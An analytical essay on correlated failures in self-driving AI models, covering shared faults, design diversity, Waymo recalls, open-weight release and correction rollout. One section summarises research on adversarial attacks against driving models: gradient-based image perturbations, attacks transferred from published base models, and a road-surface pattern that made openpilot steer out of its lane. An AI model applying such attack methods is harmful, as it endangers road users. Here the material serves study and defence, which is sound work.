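Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, with θ = 0.1, and the other 99% are easy, with θ = 0.0001. Then

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

E[θ]² ≈ 0.0000012

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001

Each model fails in one scene in 910, and both fail together in one in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail in only one scene in about 830,000. Joint failures are about 83 times as common as that because 91% of all failures happen in hard scenes. When one model has failed, the scene is probably hard, so the other has a 9% chance of failing as well.

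Installing the same model twice is about 11 times worse again. If both copies receive the same input, whenever one fails the other does too, which happens once in 910 scenes. Two copies with slightly different inputs can do better. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, gives the example of a line of Tandem computers that ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. The computers survived 82% of the failures that software caused, because many of the faults appeared only in a particular momentary state. Two copies of a driving model with cameras in different places might similarly recover from a momentary miss, but probably not from a fault such as never having learned what an overturned lorry looks like.

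A majority vote among three models has a further weakness. For a scene of difficulty θ, at least two of the three fail with probability

3θ² − 2θ³

When θ, the chance that a single model is wrong, is 0.1, the vote is wrong with probability 0.028, so it helps a great deal. When θ is 0.7, the vote is wrong with probability 0.784, which is worse than a single model. In scenes that most developers' models get wrong, adding more models makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

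### Designs that differ on purpose

The teams in Eckhardt and Lee's model are separate but draw on the same pool of methods, so they find the same scenes hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

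The covariance is negative if the scenes that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. Suppose method A relies on a camera and 1% of scenes are hard for it, mostly because of low sun. Method B relies on radar, and a different 1% are hard for it, such as those with stationary objects beside metal barriers. The results below use the same values of θ as before.

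| Invented example | Both fail in one scene in |
|---|---|
| The same model twice, with the same input | 910 |
| Two models, same method | 10,000 |
| Different methods, a tenth of the hard scenes in common | 98,000 |
| Independent failures | 830,000 |
| Different methods, no hard scenes in common | 4.8 million |

If even a tenth of the hard scenes are hard for both methods, joint failures are about eight times as frequent as they would be if the two methods failed independently. They are still only about a tenth as frequent as with two models built by the same method.

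Littlewood, Popov and Strigini see no way at present to justify assuming that the covariance is negative for a real system. They also warn that a second design can be very different from the first and still be a bad choice. If it fails too often in the scenes that are hard for the first, two versions both built by the better method may be safer.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether the benefit of using different software versions side by side outweighs the drawbacks. Airbus did this in the A320, A330 and A340, although it did not rely on it for certification. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements.

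Testing can also make separately built versions more alike in their remaining faults. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. If two self-driving teams both test in AlpaSim and fix the failures they find there, their remaining faults will tend to be ones AlpaSim cannot reveal.

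### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that would decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were asked not to discuss it with each other. Each of the 27 versions first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million further tests and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

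Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, this would have happened in about 126 tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. One version written in Virginia failed 2,297 times, and one written across the country in Irvine failed 936 times. If the failures had been independent, they would have coincided about twice, but they coincided 325 times.

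Most of the faults that programs shared were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot the case in which the points form an angle of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. They estimate that about half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs.

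The same data also show a benefit from using multiple versions, although later readers often took the result as a reason not to use them at all. When Knight and Leveson combined the versions into every possible group of three, with each group deciding by majority vote, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. Some groups were less reliable than some single versions, so a carmaker couldn't assume that its own combination would match the average.

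Students wrote the programs, which were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. A driving model with billions of weights is very different, so we can't use the factor of ten to predict what two such models would achieve. But the reason the programs failed together seems likely to apply to driving models too. Low sun, a half-hidden pedestrian and an unusual road layout are hard for nearly every camera-based model, whoever trained it.

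### Do learned models make the same mistakes?

The best large measurement of shared errors comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% for random guessing, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with 33%.

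They were partly testing the component-sharing hypothesis, which Bommasani and colleagues had studied in 2022. It holds that models with parts in common, such as training data or a base model, are more likely to produce the same outputs. The results support it, but the shared features they measured had a modest effect. On the first leaderboard, sharing a basic architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. Two models that shared neither still agreed on their errors about three times as often as chance would predict.

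More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question all appear to fail together. But the pattern also fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Once models have mastered the easy questions, the ones they still get wrong are hard for all of them.

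Sharing weights links models' errors much more strongly than sharing an architecture does. The study included two closely related Meta models, a language model and a version that also handles images. They gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. That pair is probably the nearest equivalent to two companies that retrain the same driving model. Another pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of such questions, although neither company has publicly described a connection. A deployer who buys two closed models as independent checks on each other may therefore get two that make nearly the same mistakes.

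These figures show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed, while Eckhardt and Lee's formula concerns how often both fail. Both rates matter for a car. When both models fail, comparing their planned paths reveals that something is wrong only if the paths differ. For example, if one model plans to turn left and the other to go straight on, the car can detect the disagreement and slow down.

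*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair because the vote includes the weaker models. Still, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote failed on about 14% of them even though some model had the right answer.

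Driving models need the same kind of count, and published simulator results nearly provide it. The retrained openpilot scored zero in 35 of 433 AlpaSim scenes, and a KE:SAI model scored zero in 63 of the same scenes. If their failures were independent, both would fail in about 5 scenes (35 × 63 ÷ 433). If the KE:SAI model failed in every scene where the retrained openpilot did, both would fail in 35. Anyone with the scene-by-scene results could find the true number in minutes. In the *LaWanle* turn tests, some models tended to stall and others to leave the road, which gives some reason for optimism, but models that fail in different ways can still fail at the same junctions.

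### Shared failures in Waymo's fleet

Waymo's cars show that many vehicles can share a fault without using an open-weight model, because they all run the company's own driving software. In April 2026, one of the cars had an incident at a freeway construction zone. In *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, Jacobs reports five similar events in Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes, although Waymo had restricted freeway driving in such situations shortly after the April incidents.

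Twelve of these 13 events happened on just two days. Unrelated errors would be unlikely to cluster like this. Waymo said the software could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If one of the cars misreads an arrangement of cones, the next one that comes past is likely to misread it too. Some human drivers might also make that mistake, but they would not all make it.

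The faults affected thousands of vehicles at a time. The construction-zone fault was in all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Another fault, which could lead a car to slow down and then drive into standing water, affected both the fifth and sixth generations of the system, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over faults involving closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

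Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway events, and its injury crash rate is still far below the human benchmark. A fleet can have a low average crash rate even if its outcomes vary widely. A shared fault also has the advantage that it needs to be found only once. The hand-signal fault was revealed by a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

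The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 was a different kind of common failure, because most of the cars behaved roughly as Waymo had designed them to. A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote employee. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the surge in requests created a backlog. Cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

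A small remote staff can handle these requests on an ordinary day, when they come at scattered times, but not when the whole fleet needs help at once. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and ten employees can each answer one request a minute. About three requests arrive per minute, and the staff can answer ten. If a blackout makes every moving car ask once every ten minutes, the cars initially send 100 requests a minute, and after 15 minutes about 700 of them are stopped, waiting for help.

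The cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up firefighters on their way to the substation. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

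When a single self-driving car meets something it cannot interpret, stopping is usually the safest response. It is much less safe when several hundred cars stop at once, and a company that tests one car at a time would not discover this. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxi fleets can handle an earthquake.

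If fifty small companies had been running the same open model during the blackout, perhaps only some of their fleets would have stalled, because each company would have had its own remote staff and its own rule for when a car should ask them for help. But the city would have had to reach all fifty to get the cars off the road, and it had trouble reaching even one company. Waymo could suspend its whole San Francisco service with a single decision, but the publisher of an open model cannot suspend the services that use it.

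### Whether open release adds variety

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing them increases variety. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration makes this case in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found that open weights bring more developers into AI, including those with few resources, and take market control away from a handful of large companies. The report is about large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, and it does not discuss failures on the road. But the reasoning also applies to driving, since a company that can't afford to train a model can still adapt an open one.

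NTIA also points out that adapting a published model takes far fewer resources than training one from scratch, and expects this gap to widen. Many new developers will therefore start from the same weights, so having more developers does not necessarily make errors more independent.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes an entry in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge by three researchers at Japanese universities. They could probably not have built it without published components. They started from the weights of Qwen-Drive-1.0, used NVIDIA's public driving data and Alpamayo 1.5's way of representing a path, and built on code from KE:SAI. A new driving system from a new team adds variety, but any flaw in Qwen-Drive's understanding of images could be in this system too.

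Whether sharing increases or reduces variety depends on what the deployers would have used otherwise. A simple measure is the chance that two vehicles picked at random use the same model, which equals the sum of the squared market shares. Suppose three closed suppliers have 60%, 30% and 10% of the vehicles:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

If an open model takes 30% of the market and leaves the suppliers with 40%, 20% and 10%, the chance falls to 0.30. If it takes 80% and leaves them with 10%, 5% and 5%, the chance rises to about 0.66. In this invented market, an open model adds variety as one choice among several but reduces it once nearly everyone uses it.

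The same measure overstates the problem if deployers change the model substantially, because two retrained versions will not share every fault. It understates the problem if the closed suppliers train on the same public datasets or on the open model's outputs. Regulators would need to know which models were derived from which, and companies do not usually publish this.

### Independent safety layers

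Deployers using the same model can protect themselves from its faults by adding a separate layer that intervenes when the model is about to do something dangerous. The second driving system in NVIDIA's in-car software does this. On its product page, NVIDIA describes such "independent safety safeguards" as part of the Alpamayo Stack and lists models, simulation tools and datasets under the open platform, so a company that downloads only the weights has to build or buy its own safeguards. The page gives no test results showing how many of the model's errors the safeguards catch.

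Hiratsuka and colleagues did measure this for a much simpler layer, though only in simulation. Their driving model often failed to brake for slower or stationary vehicles ahead. They added an emergency brake that uses a small published object detector, trained on everyday photographs. It looks for people, cars, bicycles and a few other types of road user within 1.3 metres of either side of the planned path, and estimates the distance d and the closing speed c. It then calculates how hard the car would have to brake:

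required braking = c² ÷ (2 × (d − 2.5 − 0.4 × c))

The 2.5 metres are a safety gap, and the 0.4 seconds allow for delay. The layer slows the car if the required braking exceeds 3 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, it starts braking about 40 metres from a stationary vehicle.

They ran the system twice on the same 150 AlpaSim scenes, with and without the brake.

| Scenes out of 150, average of two runs | Without brake | With brake |
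|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 34 | 11 |
| Hit from behind | 15 | 24 |
| Left the road | 22.5 | 29 |

The brake reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds, a large effect for a layer that needs about 0.2 gigabytes of memory beside the model's 11.6. The effect is probably somewhat smaller in new scenes, since the researchers chose the brake's thresholds using the same 150 scenes. Another vehicle hit the car from behind in over 50% more scenes. The simulator does not count these collisions as the car's fault, but they can still hurt people in both vehicles. More scenes also ended off the road, perhaps because a car that avoids a collision drives further and has more time to make a steering mistake, which an emergency brake can't correct.

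This layer is also only partly independent of the driving model. It uses the same front camera, so low sun could blind both at once. It also searches for obstacles only near the model's planned path. In six of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions in one run, the obstacle was about two metres to the side and entered the search area too late or not at all. The researchers had narrowed that area to prevent needless braking. By Littlewood and Miller's reasoning, a radar or lidar layer with its own search area should fail together with the model less often, but it costs more.

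To judge any such layer, a deployer needs to know what share of the model's failures the layer misses. Here it missed 11 of 34, or about a third. Its miss rate over all scenes would look much better, because that rate includes the many easy scenes in which the model needs no help.

Separate layers can reduce the chance that many fleets are exposed at once by more than they reduce the average number exposed. Suppose the 20 fleets from the first example share a model, and each company builds its own layer with a one-in-three chance of missing the model's fault. The expected number of fleets exposed to the fault falls from 1 to 0.33, while the chance that at least ten are exposed falls from 5% to about 0.5%. If all 20 companies buy the same layer, the expected number is still 0.33, but the chance that at least ten are exposed is 1.7%, because that layer misses the fault in every fleet or in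 none.

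## Attacks on published models and the spread of corrections

The crashes considered so far happen when a vehicle encounters a situation its model can't handle. An attacker can create such a situation on purpose, such as by putting a misleading pattern where a car's camera will see it. If the model is published, the attacker can study its weights beforehand, and one pattern may work on the vehicles of many companies. The companies and outside researchers can also study the weights to make the model more robust. The effect on the failure rate depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from access to the weights, and on how soon a correction reaches the vehicles.

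### What the weights reveal

A driving model calculates its plan from the brightness of every pixel in the camera image. Anyone with the weights can work out how much each pixel influences the plan, and in which direction, then change the image to increase the model's errors. Engineers do almost the same calculation during training to find how to change the weights to reduce errors.

Tiny changes can have a large effect if they all push the same way. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, and a slight change to any one of them moves the car's plan by one tiny unit. Random changes to all the pixels mostly cancel out and typically move the plan by about 1,000 units, the square root of a million, while changes that all push in the same direction move it by a million. Real models are less regular, but the example shows why a model that works well despite rain and dirt can fail on a pattern that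 looks harmless to a person.

Without the weights, an attacker has to show the model many pictures and observe what it does. This takes between 1,000 and 100,000 attempts, according to *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025). But a closed model is not completely hidden. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) notes that attackers can buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its software, as others had already done with Tesla's Autopilot.

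Published weights are just as useful to defenders. A deployer can look for the images that most mislead its model, add them to the training data, and check whether a proposed defence works. With a closed model, only the supplier and the people it authorises can do this properly.

### Attacks on retrained and unrelated models

Keeping a retrained version of a published model secret may give it little protection from attack. Arakelyan and colleagues tested this by training 352 image classifiers from published base models, using various tuning methods and datasets. Attacks calculated from the public base model alone worked better on the retrained classifiers than a strong method based on repeated attempts, and often almost as well as attacks with full access. These classifiers don't drive, but the result may well apply to driving models whose developers keep the original vision part. The group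 that retrained openpilot, for example, left comma.ai's vision encoder unchanged.

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks carry over between unrelated models. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four driving planners in simulation and found that the attacks hardly carried over between unrelated designs but partly carried over within a family that shared a vision component. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three open vision-language driving models, also in simulation, and found that attacks designed for one model kept 73% to 91% of their effectiveness against the others.

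The kind of attack may explain the difference. Bouzidi and colleagues made faint changes to the camera image, which can easily disappear when another model resizes the image. Fernandez and colleagues used visible patterns on roadside displays, which survive resizing better. In both studies, attacks transferred better between models with similar vision components. Companies that use the same published weights are therefore easier to attack together than companies with separate models, but separate models may not offer much protection if their vision components are similar.

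### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Software engineers had the same dispute about publishing source code long before there were open driving models. Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), argued that under ideal conditions openness makes no difference to security. Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, started from models of the kind that Bishop and Bloomfield had developed for ordinary failures. After t hours of testing and repair,

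rate of security failures ≈ K ÷ t

where K depends on how good the code was at the start. Now suppose that keeping the code secret makes every flaw λ times as hard to find. In t hours, the defenders find only what they would have found in t/λ hours with open code. By itself, this would raise the failure rate to K ÷ (t/λ). But attackers also need λ times as long to find each remaining flaw, so

K ÷ (t/λ) ÷ λ = K ÷ t

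and λ cancels out. If λ is 10, the closed system has ten times as much left for attackers to find, and they find it ten times as slowly.

Some readers took this to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. In a later restatement, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), Anderson mentions the consternation this caused. The original paper has a section on conditions that break the equivalence, several of which matter for cars.

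The balance holds only if λ applies to both attackers and defenders. If the developer's engineers test with full access and attackers have none, the closed system is up to λ times safer. Anderson considered this advantage short-lived for ordinary software, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more testing than the company's own staff. His argument is less convincing for attacks on cars, because customers who drive a closed system for millions of miles test it against ordinary traffic and will almost never meet a pattern designed to mislead it. Most testing against attacks has to be deliberate, and with a closed model the supplier's own staff, who have the weights, probably do most of it.

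A large number of rare flaws also favours attackers. In Anderson's example, a system has a million flaws, each of which appears once in a billion hours. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. Defenders who test for a million hours find about 1,000 flaws, so there is only a 0.1% chance that they have already removed the one the attacker finds. Testing then achieves little whether the system is open or closed, while secrecy still slows the attacker by a factor of λ. Neural networks may be close to this extreme, since they could misclassify so many possible images.

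Free-riding can weaken the defence of an open model. Each deployer benefits from tests that others run, so each may do too little testing. Anderson cites an analysis by the economist Hal Varian in which total effort falls short of the ideal for this reason, although reliability still improves as more people take part.

Other departures from the ideal favour openness. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM typically didn't repair a fault in its mainframe operating systems until the eighth report. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months to correct a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent that time arguing about which department was to blame. Users of an open model don't have to wait for such a vendor. We can't tell from the theory which of these effects is larger for cars, so the practical evidence matters more.

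### The road-surface attack on openpilot

Sato and colleagues studied whether a pattern on the road surface could make openpilot steer out of its lane. In 80 scenes based on recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took less than a second on average. They assumed that a driver needs 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard, so even an attentive driver would usually have been too late.

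They also tested a Toyota Camry on a quiet dead-end road at 45 km/h, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They fed the effect of the attack directly into the software instead of putting a pattern on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Toyota's emergency brake was switched on but did not activate in any run. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detection that the attack had distorted. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

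The study by Sato and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, because the version of openpilot they tested steered by lane lines, which the current driving model does not use for steering. Their results also can't show that closed systems resist such attacks better, since they could test only openpilot, the one production system of its kind with public code at the time.

The same public code helped defenders. Sato and colleagues had tried five standard defences that alter the image before it reaches the model. At settings that did not harm normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, did better by changing how openpilot planned. Their team, which included some of the researchers behind the attack, noticed that openpilot's confidence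 in the lane lines dropped sharply near the pattern. openpilot then relied more on a separate prediction of its path, but the attack had bent the predicted path too.

Jiao and colleagues used the drop in confidence as an alarm. When it occurred, their version estimated how far each lane line might be from its apparent position, planned more cautiously and adjusted its speed. This reduced the car's sideways deviation under attack by 55% to 90% in tests on recorded data and in a simulator. The earlier search for accidental failures in openpilot had found that its planner made too little allowance for uncertain perception, so a defence like this could also prevent some ordinary crashes. But an attacker who can read the published code can look for a pattern that doesn't set off the alarm.

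### What each safety layer prevented

Other safety systems in a car can prevent a crash when its driving model is misled. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested which safety layers help openpilot most. They ran version 0.9.7 in a simulator, with the car approaching slower traffic at 50 mph in six situations, such as a vehicle cutting in or the car ahead stopping suddenly. They directly altered the output of openpilot's perception to include the errors that earlier attacks had caused. One attack made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 metres further away than it was, another made the car steer off course, and a third combined the two.

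Without a safety layer, all 360 attacked runs ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents each arrangement prevented. Each figure is based on about 120 runs.

| Protection | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency brake that uses the attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency brake with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
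| Driver and limits on openpilot's commands | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and brake with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| Learned backup model | 33% | 40% | 23% |

An independent sensor made the emergency brake five times as effective against false distances. Cheap vehicles are more likely to lack this sensor, so their emergency brake may use the same camera as the driving model. According to the study, some cars disable the emergency brake when driver assistance is on.

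No arrangement of safeguards reliably prevented accidents from false steering. Emergency brakes can't steer a car back into its lane, so they helped only in runs where the car was also closing on the vehicle ahead and stopped before it left the lane. Alert drivers did better, preventing 78% of these accidents with a reaction time of one second but only 40% with 3.5 seconds.

The learned backup model performed badly even though the researchers gave it correct sensor data. It prevented almost all of the forward collisions caused by false distances, but in two thirds of those runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. A second model is therefore not necessarily a better addition than a simple brake.

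Adding safety layers did not always help either. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, command limits and independent emergency brake together prevented only 52%. The researchers attribute this to the brake taking priority over the driver's steering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver and command limits without the brake prevented even fewer accidents, 38%. A deployer who adds a layer to a published model has to test it together with the layers already in the car.

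These percentages apply only once an attack has worked, so they don't show how often attacks would cause crashes. openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, ten of them when the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly.

### Whether laboratory attacks work on commercial cars

Attacks that succeed in a laboratory often fail against cars people can buy. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes tests of published traffic-sign attacks on four commercial cars. Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect and two, both on the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

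The tests took place at low speed, with three runs per combination. Three failures are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs in about 6% of cases. But together, 84 runs without an effect show that most of these attacks rarely work on these cars.

The result suggests that a closed model has some protection because it differs from the models on which researchers develop their attacks. Cars that run published weights unaltered would lack this protection, because an attacker could develop the attack on the same model. Other obstacles could still protect them, such as software that combines many pictures of a sign before classifying it. A fair test would need two similar cars, one with published weights and one without, and equal effort by the attackers.

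All the attacks described here were tests by researchers. They show what a capable attacker might achieve, but they can't be used to estimate how many crashes per million miles attacks cause on public roads.

### How a correction reaches the vehicles

Once someone has found a flaw, whether accidental or deliberate, the number of further crashes depends on how many vehicles get the correction and when. Waymo's recalls are close to the ideal case, because the company owns the fleet, sends out the new software and knows which cars have installed it. But central control doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Waymo's cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes after the company imposed its first restrictions.

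An open model's publisher can release corrected weights but can't install them in anyone's vehicle. Each deployer has to notice the new version, decide to adopt it, fit it to its own vehicle and test it again. If 90% of the deployers who reach each step complete it, about 66% complete all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

Fitting is often the most laborious step. A company that has retrained or pruned the old weights would lose its changes if it simply replaced them, so it has to repeat the work on the new weights, and this may bring back the fault. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of a similar problem in language models, where further training on harmless data can weaken the developer's safeguards. A small company may also reasonably hesitate to replace a model it has tested for a year with an untested one.

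One advantage of an open model is that deployers can correct it themselves if the publisher is slow or has abandoned it, whereas customers of a closed supplier have to wait. Until new weights arrive, both kinds of deployer can keep vehicles away from the dangerous situation, for example by avoiding roads with level crossings.

The framework by Tse and colleagues was written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. It covers the most capable general-purpose models and does not discuss driving, but much of its reasoning about corrections applies to driving models too. Tse and colleagues explain that the host of a closed model can correct it for every user, while a correction to open weights works only where downstream developers adopt it. A company can publish a closed model later but can't withdraw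 one it has already published, so old copies with the flaw remain available.

The publisher may not know whom to warn. Developers of open weights can't see who uses them, which makes harm harder to remedy afterwards, according to Tse and colleagues, who cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, among their sources. They also cite it for the view that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk. Hosting websites could pass on warnings, but these could easily disappear when others upload altered versions of a model, since publishers' conditions of use do not reliably survive that step. Researchers are developing methods to identify which published model an altered one comes from, and these could help trace affected vehicles if deployers let someone examine their weights.

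The framework, which covers general-purpose models, leaves out loss of control and systemic risks because there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes them worse than closed release. The plan is to add these risks if evidence appears. This exclusion is not a finding that flaws in shared models are harmless, though it could easily be misread that way in a discussion of cars. The same part of the framework lists the spread of flaws from a few base models as an accident risk and warns that it can cause many related failures.

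### The cost of vehicles that never get the correction

Suppose vehicles with a certain model drive 50 million miles a month, and a fault in the model causes one crash per 10 million miles. The fault then causes five crashes a month. If every vehicle gets a correction after one month, the total stays at five. If a fifth of the miles never get it, those 10 million miles a month produce one more crash every month for as long as the vehicles keep driving. In general,

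crashes after T months = 5 × d + 5 × s × (T − d)

where d is the number of months until the correction and s is the share of miles that never gets it.

| Invented example | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vehicle corrected after 1 month | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Every vehicle corrected after 4 months | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Four fifths of miles corrected after 1 month | 5 | 16 | 64 |
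| Same, but half of the uncorrected miles disappear each year | 5 | about 13 | about 22 |

The second and third rows compare a slow supplier that reaches every deployer with a faster community that reaches only some of them. The community has fewer crashes for the first 16 months and more after that. If outsiders find and repair faults sooner, open release can prevent crashes even though some deployers never update. How long this advantage lasts depends on s and on how soon people scrap the old vehicles or replace their software. The result is very sensitive to the share of deployers who would install a corrected driving model, which is uncertain. If s were 5% instead of 20%, the community would have fewer crashes for the first 61 months.

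The example also assumes that the fault is equally dangerous in every vehicle. Companies that don't update may be the ones that spend least on independent sensors and testing. The fault might then cause crashes three times as often in their vehicles as in the others. If the total at the start were still five crashes a month, the uncorrected fifth of vehicles would have about two crashes a month instead of one.

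If attackers can exploit a flaw, the failure rate of old copies may rise after the correction is released. An attacker can learn what the old version can't handle by comparing the old and new weights or by reading the release notes. A closed supplier can update its customers' vehicles first and publish the details later. The publisher of an open model can give advance warning to the deployers it knows, but it can reach the rest only through a public announcement, which attackers can also read.

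## Failure rates of cheap and expensive vehicles on the road

Most of the figures so far for retrained, pruned and attacked models come from simulators. Roads and test tracks are closer to real use, but cheap and expensive cars tested there differ in sensors, software, drivers and routes all at once. The most useful comparisons are between cars that share a supplier or software but differ in other ways. Almost all of these comparisons involve closed software; openpilot is the exception.

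BMWBLOG's *The BMW iX3 Beat Tesla And Volvo* (2026) reports on a British test from November 2026, in which the magazine Auto Express scored driver assistance in seven cars. The BMW got 39 of 41 points, while the Leapmotor B10, a much cheaper Chinese car, got 8. The B10's warnings and interventions were so bad that the testers switched them off. Between these extremes, price was a poor guide to the score. The small Ford Puma Gen-E scored 31 points against 28 for the Tesla Model Y, and it equalled the far more expensive Volvo EX60 on assisted driving. These points are not failure rates, but they bear on safety because an aid can't protect drivers who find it so annoying that they turn it off. The B10 also has five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme.

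### Automatic braking in 98 million vehicles

The largest body of road evidence concerns automatic emergency braking, which both cheap and expensive cars have. It comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which competing carmakers and the US government pool data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. The carmakers shared these records but kept their braking software closed.

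PARTS does not know how far each car drove. As a substitute for mileage, it uses the number of times cars were hit from behind, which should depend on how much they drive and not on their own emergency brakes. In simplified form,

reduction = 1 − (strikes ÷ times struck, with braking) ÷ (strikes ÷ times struck, without braking)

where a strike means hitting the vehicle ahead. If cars without the system struck another vehicle 80 times for every 100 times they were struck, and cars with it did so 41 times, the reduction would be 1 − 0.41 ÷ 0.80, or about 49%. Those counts are invented, but PARTS found almost the same reduction after adjusting for driver age, weather and other factors.

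| Reduction in front-to-rear crashes | Model years 2015–2017 | Model years 2021–2023 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 45.5% | 51.6% | 49.1% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 49.1% | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 36.1% | 44.3% | 41.8% |

*A Study on Real-world Effectiveness*, an earlier analysis of the same vehicles by MITRE, which runs PARTS, reports a similar rise in the share of crashes prevented, from 46% to 52%. The newest systems still fail to prevent 48.4% of these crashes, compared with 54.5% for the oldest, a reduction of about 11%. The improvement is clearly larger than chance would explain for crashes overall, but not for serious and fatal ones.

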